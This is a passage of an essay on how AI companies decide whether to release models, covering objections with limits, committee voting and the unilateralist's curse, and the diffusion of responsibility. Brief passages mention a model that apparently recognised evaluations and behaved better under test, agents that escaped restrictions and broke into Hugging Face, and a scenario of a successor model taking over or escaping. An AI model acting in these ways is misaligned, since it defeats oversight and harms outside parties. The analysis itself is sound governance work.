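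In this argument, a company uses a new model internally to help build a more capable successor, which it then releases. If the successor has the goal of taking over and the ability to do so, it takes over after release. If not, the company uses it internally to build the next model, and the cycle continues. The catastrophe follows a public release, but the earlier model used to automate the company's research has already shaped the goals of the model that causes it. Someone who objects only when the company wants to release the dangerous model is probably too late, because the model might already appear safe, help its supporters win the political argument over its release, or escape.

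Delaying releases widens the gap between the models companies use and those the public can see. Outsiders then have less time to understand what is coming, fewer safety researchers can study the newest models, and only a few people can use them. The post argues that this also makes extreme concentration of power more likely.

The author acknowledges important reasons to delay release. In the author's view, the effect of delay on misuse by people is good in the near term, unclear over roughly one to five years, and probably bad in the long run. Public release also lets other developers use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the race and may be the biggest disadvantage of release. Delaying a release might also be a step towards slowing development itself. The author is "far from confident" that policies delaying release do more harm than good.

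Later events support part of this argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a veto over releases would not have protected Hugging Face. People at risk would also need a way to object to dangerous internal deployment.

The argument is less convincing about Mythos Preview. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The author may be right about that risk, but a hospital can have good reason to object to a release that risks a much smaller disaster. By late May, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. An earlier release would have given attackers a better chance of finding the others before they were fixed.

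The argument also has little relevance to a delay like that of adult mode, because holding back erotica does not give OpenAI's staff a more capable model than the public has. The argument applies most strongly when a company delays releasing an entire model for a long time but keeps using it for AI research.

### Objections with limits

Most of these problems come from objections that have no end date, need no explanation or apply to a whole model. A company can therefore avoid many of them by limiting the power to object.

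A developer could allow representatives of people at serious risk to delay a release once, for up to four weeks. During that time, the developer would have to investigate the objection and publish an answer. It could then proceed unless an appeal body decided otherwise. Four weeks would be enough for many software repairs, though not for long-term research on emotional dependence. Objectors who wanted an extension would have to show what more time would achieve. SCoPEx might have gone differently if the committee had specified whom the researchers should talk to and when it would review the suspension.

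The developer should also require objectors to state what harm they expect, who would suffer it and what change would satisfy them, and to disclose any financial interest in the outcome. This would expose most holdouts and rivals. A small independent panel could decide within a few days whether an objector's reasons justify a delay. The developer should not make this decision itself, because it could then dismiss any inconvenient objection. When evidence is secret, the panel could examine it privately and publish a summary.

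With graded release, a developer can act on an objection without withholding the whole model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way, giving vetted defenders cyber functions that it blocked for ordinary users. A water company's objection to those functions need not stop a teacher from using the model to plan lessons.

According to the AI Futures post, limited release probably does not bring most of the benefits of a public one, because a small group of partners cannot make society aware of what a model can do. This is a good objection to schemes like Project Glasswing. It is weaker when nearly everyone can use the model and only a few functions are blocked, although the public then learns least about the most dangerous functions.

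OpenAI had already planned a limited version of adult mode, with text but no erotic images, voice or video. It could have gone further by asking for identity documents instead of relying on age prediction. That would have addressed much of the concern about minors but given adults somewhat less privacy. It could also have started with a small trial among adult volunteers, with independent researchers who watched for signs of dependence and had the authority to stop it. The company said it lacked empirical evidence about emotional attachment, and the trial could have provided some without first giving millions of people access.

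## Whether groups judge a release better than one person

After hearing the objections to a release, a developer can have either one executive or a committee weigh them. Committee members may catch each other's mistakes, but how often they do depends on the voting rule and on whether they get their information from different places. Rival developers with similar models also form a group of sorts, because any one of them can release without asking the others.

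### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the classic argument for groups in 1785. It concerns a committee with an odd number of members that answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The argument assumes that every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right (competence) and that whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is (independence). Under these assumptions, a larger committee is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 100% as the committee grows.

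If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time in a committee of three, about 68% in a committee of five and about 98% in a committee of 101. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a committee of five does worse than a single member and is right about 32% of the time. Adding weaker members can also lower accuracy. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time.

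The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the jury theorem only makes sense if the question has a correct answer that does not depend on how the group votes. Whether a model can break into a hardened operating system is a question of this kind. It is less clear that there is a correct answer about whether the remaining risk is worth accepting, since people disagree about what would make an answer correct. The theorem therefore supports committees mainly for the factual part of a release decision.

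### When the most optimistic judge decides

A majority vote can cancel out individual mistakes, but rival developers each decide separately whether to release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several actors can do something that affects everyone. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it, and the actor with the highest estimate goes ahead. Harmful acts therefore happen too often, even if every actor is unbiased and cares only about the common good. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and only one had to do it. The grazier Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

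In the paper's model, an act has a true value *V*\*, and each of *N* actors estimates it with a random error whose cumulative distribution is *F*. If the act is harmful, so that *V*\* is negative, a single actor wrongly thinks it beneficial with probability *p*, and at least one of them does so with probability *P*:

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a release has a true value of −1 and each actor estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. A single actor will wrongly judge the release beneficial about 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 58%.

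Publishing a model's weights fits this description best, because a single company can do it and nobody can reverse it. Within a company, an executive who consults five advisers and acts on the most favourable opinion recreates the curse, even though only one person has the power to release.

How well a group judges a release depends heavily on its voting rule. Suppose five people judge a release that would be harmful, and each wrongly approves it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If any one of them can release the model alone, the chance of a harmful release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Under majority rule, at least three must make the mistake, and under unanimity, all five must. If the release would instead be beneficial and each person wrongly opposes it with probability 0.1, again independently, requiring unanimity creates a 41% chance of blocking it.

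| Who can release | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person, deciding alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic judgement then decides. A system with many vetoes would therefore block good releases even if nobody abused their veto.

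Majority rule makes both kinds of mistake rare, but one may be worse than the other. List notes in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that criminal trials often require more than a simple majority to avoid convicting the innocent. If a release needed four of the five votes, a harmful one would go ahead about 0.05% of the time and a beneficial one would fail about 8% of the time. Because a developer can reconsider a refusal but cannot take back published weights, it has good reason to require four votes for publishing them and only three for giving a few partners access.

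### When everyone reads the same evaluation

All these figures assume that the five people make their mistakes independently. Suppose they instead all vote according to the same evaluation, which misses the danger with probability 0.1. They are then all right or all wrong together, and a harmful release goes ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table, the same as if one person decided. This includes the rule requiring unanimity, which reduced the risk to 1 in 100,000 when mistakes were independent.

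Partly shared errors are almost as damaging. Suppose the evaluation misleads everybody 5% of the time, and independent mistakes bring each person's total error rate to 10%. A majority then approves a harmful release about 5.1% of the time, and adding members cannot bring this below 5%. Dietrich and List (2004) prove more generally, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually less than 100%.

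A secret ballot stops group members from copying each other's votes, but they may still make the same mistake because they have read the same report, learned the same methods or sat through the same exhausting meeting. They need different evidence, and even separate tests can fail for a common reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of several doctors who each test the same patient for a virus, but something in the patient's body makes all the tests unreliable. AI models pose a similar problem because they can recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to when Apollo Research examined it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, several evaluators could independently reach the same wrong conclusion.

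### Should an optimist defer to the others?

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone who could act alone, or block an act alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. Their paper describes three ways to do this.

The most obvious approach is for the actors to share their data and reasoning. This can fail because they don't know who the other actors are, because they still disagree afterwards, or because the information is dangerous. For example, two developers who compared new methods of attack would almost inevitably create more ways for those methods to leak.

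Actors can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. Before releasing an AI model, a developer would ask how good the release would be if every rival who could do the same had judged it to be worse. In one version of the paper's model, the value of the act varies around zero as widely as the errors in the actors' estimates. A lone actor should then go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1. Few people reason this carefully, and the value of a release can rarely be expressed as a single number.

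The remaining option is for each actor to keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do. The actors can follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. If they can't vote, each can choose to act only if they believe a majority would approve. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They resumed under guidelines agreed at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

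It is harder to say who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to act makes the voters easy to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues note that it leaves out people who could have acquired the ability and chose not to because they thought the act was a bad idea. This is a serious problem for AI, where a vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who decided against building such models. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a case in which two of the three actors able to carry out an act favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it affects oppose it. They suggest that a wider vote might be morally preferable, but leave the question open.

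The main objection to the principle is that many admirable people in history acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, because other pressures already discouraged it too much.

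A post on the forum LessWrong, *The unilateralist’s curse is mostly good*, takes the objection further, arguing that loyalty, punishment and the wish to fit in already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. These are good reasons not to silence dissenters. But Petrov prevented a catastrophe by declining to escalate, and Tubman was resisting a grave wrong. Neither resembles a company that exposes strangers to a new risk because it is more optimistic than its rivals.

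Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful test based on whether institutions will catch an individual's mistake, as they often do. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials will check for them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. By this test, a developer can be somewhat bolder in a staged release, where early problems can still stop the next stage, than in publishing weights.

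The advice to conform is also harder to apply when people's errors are correlated. If four colleagues support a release because they all read the same report, their agreement should count for little more than one opinion, and a fifth who has seen different evidence should not defer to them easily. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This would suit a release committee well, because each member would judge independently but none could release the model alone.

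### Agreeing on the reasons but not the release

A committee can also contradict itself even when every member is consistent. Suppose a company's policy allows a release only if the risk is below the threshold and the safeguards work.

| Committee member | Is the risk below the threshold? | Do the safeguards work? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
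| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The committee releases the model if it votes on each condition and then applies the policy, but not if it votes directly on the release. Whoever drafts the agenda could therefore determine the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

List shows that when a decision requires several conditions to hold, voting directly on the decision produces fewer wrong approvals but more wrong refusals than voting on each condition separately. The more accurate method depends on what the members are good at judging. Suppose there are two conditions and each member judges each one correctly 65% of the time. When both conditions hold, a member will recognise this only about 42% of the time. A large committee voting directly would then refuse nearly every safe release, so it should vote on the conditions instead.

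List also describes the opposite case, in which a space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is safe. Each expert may sense that something is wrong without knowing which component is at fault. A release committee that receives separate reports on cyberattack, biological weapons and evasion of human control could be in the same position. Suppose a model has a serious fault in one of these areas, and each of five members independently has a 60% chance of suspecting a fault but is equally likely to place it in any of the three. A majority vote on the release itself would stop it about 68% of the time. If the committee instead voted on each area separately, a majority would place the fault in the same area, and so stop the release, only about 17% of the time.

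The voting method also affects whether the company can justify its decision. If the committee in the table refuses a hospital's security team access to the model, it can't give a reason that most of its members accept. If it releases the model, it can give such reasons, but most members think the release is wrong. The safest course is to hold both kinds of vote and treat a conflict between them as a sign that the committee should investigate further.

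### What happens in real groups

The jury theorem is about votes, but real committees also talk, which can help them discover what no single member knows. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* illustrates this with a criminal case, which can be adapted to a release. Suppose three managers all know the same two reasons to release a model, and each also knows one different reason not to. Each would vote for release, knowing two reasons for it and only one against. If they told each other everything, they would have two reasons for and three against.

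Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to test whether groups pool what their members know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a version in which three judges choose between two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. The researchers tell every judge all of A's weaknesses and all of B's strengths, but divide the other facts among the judges. Each judge therefore sees two strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and two weaknesses for B, and prefers B, the worse candidate. The judges could correct this by pooling what they know, but groups rarely do, partly because they mostly discuss facts that everyone has already seen.

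Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups whose members each had only part of the information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, but they did not necessarily bring out more of the unshared ones. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites the same analysis as finding that groups tend to keep the option most members preferred before the discussion.

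These experiments suggest that an executive who read every report might do better than a committee whose members had each read only one. They do not show that one person with only a single member's share of the information would do better.

The best evidence on conformity among experts comes from the FDA advisory committees that vote on new drugs. Members used to vote one after another, and later voted simultaneously. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate how often members followed earlier votes instead of their own judgement. About half were willing to do this, and about 9% of sequential votes were cast this way. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to follow others. The estimates depend on a statistical model of how members vote, since nobody can observe private judgements directly, but they support simultaneous voting.

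Voting simultaneously does not remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings from 1997 to 2005 at which members of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices disagreed. Members whose seats led them to speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Simple copying cannot explain this, because members who copied others would have joined the majority. The early speakers may have shaped the discussion and won over most of the others. If so, a chief executive who speaks first could influence a committee's decision without voting.

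Committees are not reliably more cautious than individuals either. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combines 126 measured effects from 33 articles and reports an overall shift towards risk, although earlier findings had been mixed. Differences in ability also matter, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs with similar ability at a perceptual task gained from deciding together, while pairs with unequal ability did worse than their better member. A biosecurity specialist might likewise lose accuracy by compromising with a product manager on a question about viruses.

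### What a developer's committee has in common

Outsiders would need a developer's voting records to run a similar study of its release committee. Without those records, they can only compare the committee's likely situation with Condorcet's assumptions. The committee probably meets the competence assumption fairly well, at least on technical questions, because few people know more about a new model than the company's senior staff. It meets the independence assumption much less well.

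The members rely largely on the same data. If an internal report like the one on Astra's safeguards omits a weakness, ten careful readers may all miss it. The members also share an employer, so they are likely to have learned similar methods and to depend on the same executives for promotion. If they own shares in the company, a successful launch could make all of them richer. This incentive is worse than a shared random error because it pushes every member towards approval. Even a unanimous vote then gives the public less assurance than it appears to.

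A company can reduce some of these problems with little effort. Members could write down their judgements and reasons before they meet, so that the first speaker cannot influence them all. Each member could first present evidence that only they have seen, particularly evidence against release, and everyone could vote simultaneously after the discussion. Discussion makes their judgements more alike, but it usually makes them better informed too, so a developer shouldn't keep its experts apart to preserve their independence.

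Adding people to a decision does not in itself add evidence that the company lacks. For example, a committee of any size that had seen only Irregular's tests of Astra would have underestimated the model's ability to attack hardened targets. An outside member who reads only the company's report relies on the same data as the company's staff. Even without a vote, a hospital association can provide new data if it knows how long its members take to install a software fix.

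## What sharing responsibility does to it

Sharing a release decision changes who has to answer for it. Suppose five executives vote unanimously to release a model, and an attacker uses it to lock a hospital out of its patient records. The hospital will want to know who should have foreseen the attack, who will explain the decision, who is to blame and who will pay. People use the word "responsibility" for all four, but sharing a decision does not affect them all in the same way.

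### Four meanings of responsibility

| Meaning | What it requires | What sharing can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Taking reasonable steps beforehand to prevent harm | Everyone has the whole duty, but each may leave the work to the others |
| Answerability | Explaining and defending the decision afterwards | Several people can give a full account, or each can refer the question to someone else |
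| Blame | Having acted wrongly without a good excuse | It depends on what each person did and knew |
| Legal liability | Paying compensation or a penalty | A court can divide the sum |

A person can have one of these without the others. For example, Jason Kwon of OpenAI answered to the Australian parliament for the company's slow warning about the Medicare breach, whether or not he was personally to blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution.

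Sharing responsibility sometimes increases the total amount of it. If two executives must both check that a model's safeguards work, and both approve the model without checking, each has failed completely, and neither is even partly excused by the other's failure. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he denied that responsibility is like a bucket that holds less once some is taken out.

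Compensation is a fixed sum, so the more one company pays, the less the other owes. If an attack costs a hospital £1 million, a court might make the developer pay 60% and the firm that ran the model 40%. To protect victims, many legal systems let the hospital claim the full amount from either company, which must then recover the other's share itself.

Sharing responsibility can also reduce the total care taken. Suppose one careful reviewer would find a dangerous flaw 80% of the time. The company appoints three reviewers instead, and each is less careful because of the other two and finds the flaw only 30% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is lower than the single reviewer's 80%.

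### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or pressure excuses it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that holds a minister responsible for things she could neither know about nor prevent. He also rejected blaming everyone equally, because that lets the people who did most of the damage hide among those who did little. Under his approach, an evaluator who exaggerates a test result and an executive who ignores a warning could both be to blame for the same release, but for different things.

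Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software was faulty, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safety locks, tested the machine poorly and responded slowly to reports of injuries. Nissenbaum found three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software but refuse liability for it. AI makes it more tempting to blame the computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their own targets, but people at OpenAI had designed the tests and the restrictions the agents escaped.

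In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees examined the extreme case, called a void or responsibility gap, in which a group causes a bad outcome but it would be unfair to hold any member responsible. In their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they were capable of choosing, helped cause it and had a reasonable opportunity not to.

Under this test, all five executives contributed to a release they approved unanimously, even though each can truthfully make the common excuse that it would have passed without them. Any three votes were enough, and each executive's vote was a necessary part of some group of three. Each executive could also have voted no.

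A responsibility void is more likely when nobody had a fair chance to see the danger. Suppose evaluators accurately report that a test found nothing, and executives reasonably rely on the report. But the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and nobody was assigned to check for this. The hospital loses its records even though everyone did what the company asked of them. Even then, it may be fair to hold whoever designed the procedure responsible for leaving out that check.

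When a developer keeps secret who made a release decision, outsiders can easily conclude, wrongly, that no one was responsible for it. OpenAI may know exactly who decided to release GPT-6 Astra, but a hospital cannot question that person without knowing who they are.

### Holding the company responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and assess the options, and control which one it takes. A company with working procedures for gathering evidence and acting on it can meet these conditions. A group can also reach a decision that most of its members would reject, as in the discursive dilemma, so the members' individual faults may not account for all of the wrong the group did. If only individuals could be responsible, people could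 organise themselves so that nobody was responsible for the harm they did together.

Pettit uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep. The captain assumed they were shut because nobody had reported otherwise, and managers had turned down requests for a warning light on the bridge. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But a manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because English law required proof that a sufficiently senior individual was also guilty. Parliament removed that requirement in 2007.

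This is a good reason to hold an AI company responsible for a careless release even if no single employee was careless enough to deserve much blame. But it does not justify holding only the company responsible. A company cannot go to prison, and a fine falls on its shareholders and perhaps its staff, while the executive who overrode a warning may keep a bonus. List and Pettit agree that the group's responsibility does not excuse its members.

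### Whose judgement, imposed on whom

Joint decisions are arguably easier to justify because no one imposes a private judgement on everybody else. An executive who decides alone to accept a 2% risk of a serious attack makes other people live with her attitude to risk. If five people with different attitudes have to agree, the release cannot depend on one person's optimism or ambition.

The argument works well for a town whose residents vote on how much to spend on flood defences, because the voters are the people who might drown. It works badly for a committee of executives, because to a hospital outside the company, the judgement of five employees is about as private as that of one. Sharing the decision makes it less of an imposition only to the extent that the people at risk, or their representatives, take part.

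The counter-argument is that joint decisions leave the people affected with no one to ask for a justification. A justification has to come from someone who can answer further questions about it. Suppose one executive votes for a release because she thinks the risk is low, another because he trusts the safeguards, and another because he expects a rival to release a similar model anyway. Their committee has made a decision without a shared reason. If the hospital asks for the reason, it may get three different explanations or a statement vague enough to cover them all.

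This is a serious defect, but a committee can repair it. Appeal courts often decide in panels, and the judges publish an opinion that gives the majority's reasons and names its author. Judges who disagree can publish a dissent. A release committee could similarly agree on its reasons and appoint one member to defend them. This would give outsiders someone to question while preserving whatever the group adds to the decision.

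### Protection from regret

People share decisions partly to make better ones, but they may also want protection from regret and blame. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, tested this idea with lotteries, in experiments with 125 and 496 participants. In each of 48 rounds, participants first decided whether to play alone or as one of five voters in a group, then chose between two lotteries. Afterwards they saw the results of both, so they knew what they had missed.

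People who had just done badly alone were more likely to join a group in the next round than people who had done well. This fits the idea that groups offer protection, but people who had done badly in a group were also more likely to leave it, so some may have just wanted a change. About half the participants made the same choice in more than 90% of rounds. The rest of each group consisted only of votes recorded from earlier players, and no one could win more than an extra dollar or pound.

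People gave less weight to the lotteries' expected payoffs when they voted in a group, which is more worrying for release committees. They were also less influenced by the regret they might feel later. Fear of regret can distort a decision, so reducing its influence may help, but paying less attention to the likely results probably wouldn't.

Sharing responsibility also gives people an excuse when a decision turns out badly. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* notes that when no weapons of mass destruction were found in Iraq, intelligence agencies defended themselves by claiming that "everyone had agreed at the time". People also tend to claim more responsibility for good results than for bad ones, according to *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership*. Members of a release committee may therefore remember a successful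 launch as their own decision and a disastrous one as the committee's.

### When refusing seems pointless

The clearest evidence that groups can make people behave worse comes from a rather grim experiment. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered participants in Bonn €10 each if they agreed to the killing of a healthy mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, and all eight would die if even one person took the money. (The mice came from laboratories that would otherwise have killed them all, as participants learned afterwards.)

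Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of the 128 people who decided in groups. One person taking the money was enough to kill all the mice in a group, and this happened in every group.

The economists explain the difference by how likely people think it is that their own choice will matter. Suppose someone counts the €10 as worth 1 and the death of the mice as a cost of *c*, and believes with probability *p* that everybody else will refuse. Taking the money gives her 1 − *c*. Refusing saves the mice only if everybody else also refuses, so on average it gives her −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is at least as good for her whenever

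*c* ≤ 1/*p*

Someone who decides alone has a *p* of 1 and takes the money only if she thinks it is worth at least as much as the mice. If she is in a group and believes there is a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse, she takes the money even if she thinks killing the mice is up to ten times as bad as losing €10. Taking it makes the others' refusals less likely to matter, which tempts them to take the money too. As this reasoning predicts, people who thought their choice was unlikely to matter took the money more often, though a minority refused even when they were certain that refusing would change nothing.

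Falk and colleagues found much the same when the choice was between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer.

| How people decided | Kept the money, first round | What happened to the donations |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | Each person decided about their own |
| In groups of eight, all at once | 58.3% | No group made its donation |
| In groups of eight, one after another | 72.1% | 2 of 30 groups made their donation |

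After learning that somebody had destroyed their group's donation, people in the simultaneous groups played again, and the share who kept the money rose to about 71%. That share hardly changed among people who decided alone. In the groups that decided in turn, nearly everyone kept the money once somebody before them had. But those who went first were about as generous in the first round as people deciding alone, perhaps because nobody had yet given them an excuse.

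The experiment resembles competition between developers more than a vote inside one of them, since one willing developer is enough for a release. The argument that a rival would release anyway therefore becomes more tempting each time somebody acts on it. The participants were mostly students with €10 at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence of how executives would behave, but executives face a similar incentive.

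Inside a company, the voting rule determines how much of this excuse remains. On a committee of five that decides by majority, one member's vote matters only if the other four split evenly. If each of them independently approves with probability 0.9, this happens about 5% of the time, so a doubtful member can easily conclude that objecting is pointless. If a release needs all five votes, one refusal stops it, which removes the excuse. Members may still approve carelessly, though, because they expect someone else to catch a mistake.

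### Delegating the blame

An executive can also avoid blame by letting somebody else decide. Bartling and Fischbacher studied this with groups of four at the University of Zurich in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). Player A could divide 20 points equally, 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterward, one of the two people who stood to lose could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

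If A delegated and B chose the unfair division, the victims mostly punished B and almost spared A, even though A had gained just as much. About 40% of the Bs chose the unfair division, so delegating earned A about 6.6 points on average before any punishment (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5), compared with 5 for choosing the fair division. Players in A's position seem to have understood this, since they delegated three times as often when the victims could punish as when they could not. When other participants played ten rounds, delegation became more common, and the victims did not learn to punish A more.

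In another version, A could delegate only to a die. A escaped some punishment this way, but less than by delegating to a person. Real companies have better reasons to delegate, such as expertise. Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately excluded these reasons from the experiment, but they suggest that firms also hire consultants partly to avoid blame. They quote an American consultancy that advertised interim executives who could take unpopular decisions and then move on, leaving their successors "untainted".

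A chief executive could use a safety committee in the same way. She would appoint its members, tell them how much the company needed the launch and then defer to their judgement. If the release went wrong, the public might well blame the committee.

People are quite good at assigning blame when they can see who did what. *Blame and praise: Responsibility attribution patterns in decision chains* (2024) describes an experiment in which five voters decided in turn how to divide money between themselves and five recipients. The recipients could then reward or punish each voter, and they mostly did so based on how that person had voted and whether the vote had been decisive. If an AI company announces only that its leadership approved a release, a hospital has no such information.

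### A named decision owner

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a specific person, rather than a committee or a job title, should own every consequential decision, with the authority to take it and a duty to answer for it afterwards. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision. Somebody would later add the outcome. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary with the owner's name. Challengers' names would stay with the supervisor, so that junior staff could object without being punished.

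The proposal directly addresses the problem of many hands, because it prevents responsibility for a decision from being lost in a committee. It also covers the decisions leading up to a release, of which there may be hundreds. At OpenAI, for example, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into Hugging Face. If one person had been responsible for deciding in May whether to investigate, that person would at least have had to write down a reason for not doing so.

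But a named owner could become a scapegoat. Pascale Willemsen and colleagues found that people blame a boss considerably more than an employee for the same kind of bad consequence, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum. An owner with power may deserve the extra blame. The greater danger is that a company will give the title to somebody with little power. Like player B in the Zurich experiment, that person would take the punishment while the person who delegated the decision escaped it.

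Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate much of this. In their proposal, the owner must be senior enough for naming them to matter, and the company must not be able to erase the trail of responsibility by replacing them. The challenge must come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. Any later review examines the institution as well as the owner, and the reviewers defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The record can also protect an owner by showing that the chief executive set an impossible deadline or that the evaluators left out a weakness.

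Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to name a senior manager for each important area of the business, and they can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a regulatory breach in that area. When the bank TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the company running the new system was ready.

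Abarca had authority over the work and could have demanded better evidence, so he was not simply a scapegoat. The bank also paid a fine nearly 600 times as large as his. But an independent review had criticised TSB's board for not asking enough questions, and the regulators do not seem to have fined its members or the chief executive of the time. Naming an owner made it easier to hold one person to account, but did much less to hold everyone else who had contributed to account.

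Personal exposure can also make decisions worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that too much exposure leads people to choose the option that is easiest to defend, while too little makes the name "decoration". Few people would blame an AI executive for attacks that a withheld model could have prevented, so the record should also cover decisions to delay or withhold a model, with the reasons.

There is still little evidence for the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues base it mainly on older practices, such as surgeons signing consent forms and auditors signing accounts, and acknowledge that the theory they draw on does not prove it will work. Three of the four also work on tools for this kind of review. The proposal is still worth trying because publishing a name and a record costs little compared with training a model. The company as a whole should remain liable, and whoever appoints the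 owner should be accountable for giving them enough authority, time and information.

### From the developer to the firm that deploys the model

Developers also share responsibility with the companies that deploy their models, such as a bank that builds a frontier model into its loan system or a hospital that uses one to sort referrals. These deployers decide what the model may do there and who checks the results.

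In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the deployer should have the final say over each important action. The developer knows the model best, but it does not know a bank's contracts, local rules or approval procedures, and it does not bear most of the consequences if an action goes wrong. Wang calls the danger of giving the developer the final say "authority without consequence". He finds that public frameworks in the United States, Singapore and Japan mostly give responsibility for everyday use to the organisations that use AI, while the EU puts more duties on developers. Wang is partly arguing for a control system from his own earlier work, but his basic point is sound, since OpenAI could not sensibly approve every loan.

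His argument does not extend to releases, and he largely accepts this. He still wants developers to have strong authority over whether to release models with dangerous capabilities. The deployer is also not always the one who bears the consequences. If a hospital sends a patient home because its model missed an illness, the hospital may have to pay, but the patient suffers. And when a criminal uses a model to attack a water company, no responsible deployer is involved, so the developer cannot pass on its responsibility for that risk.

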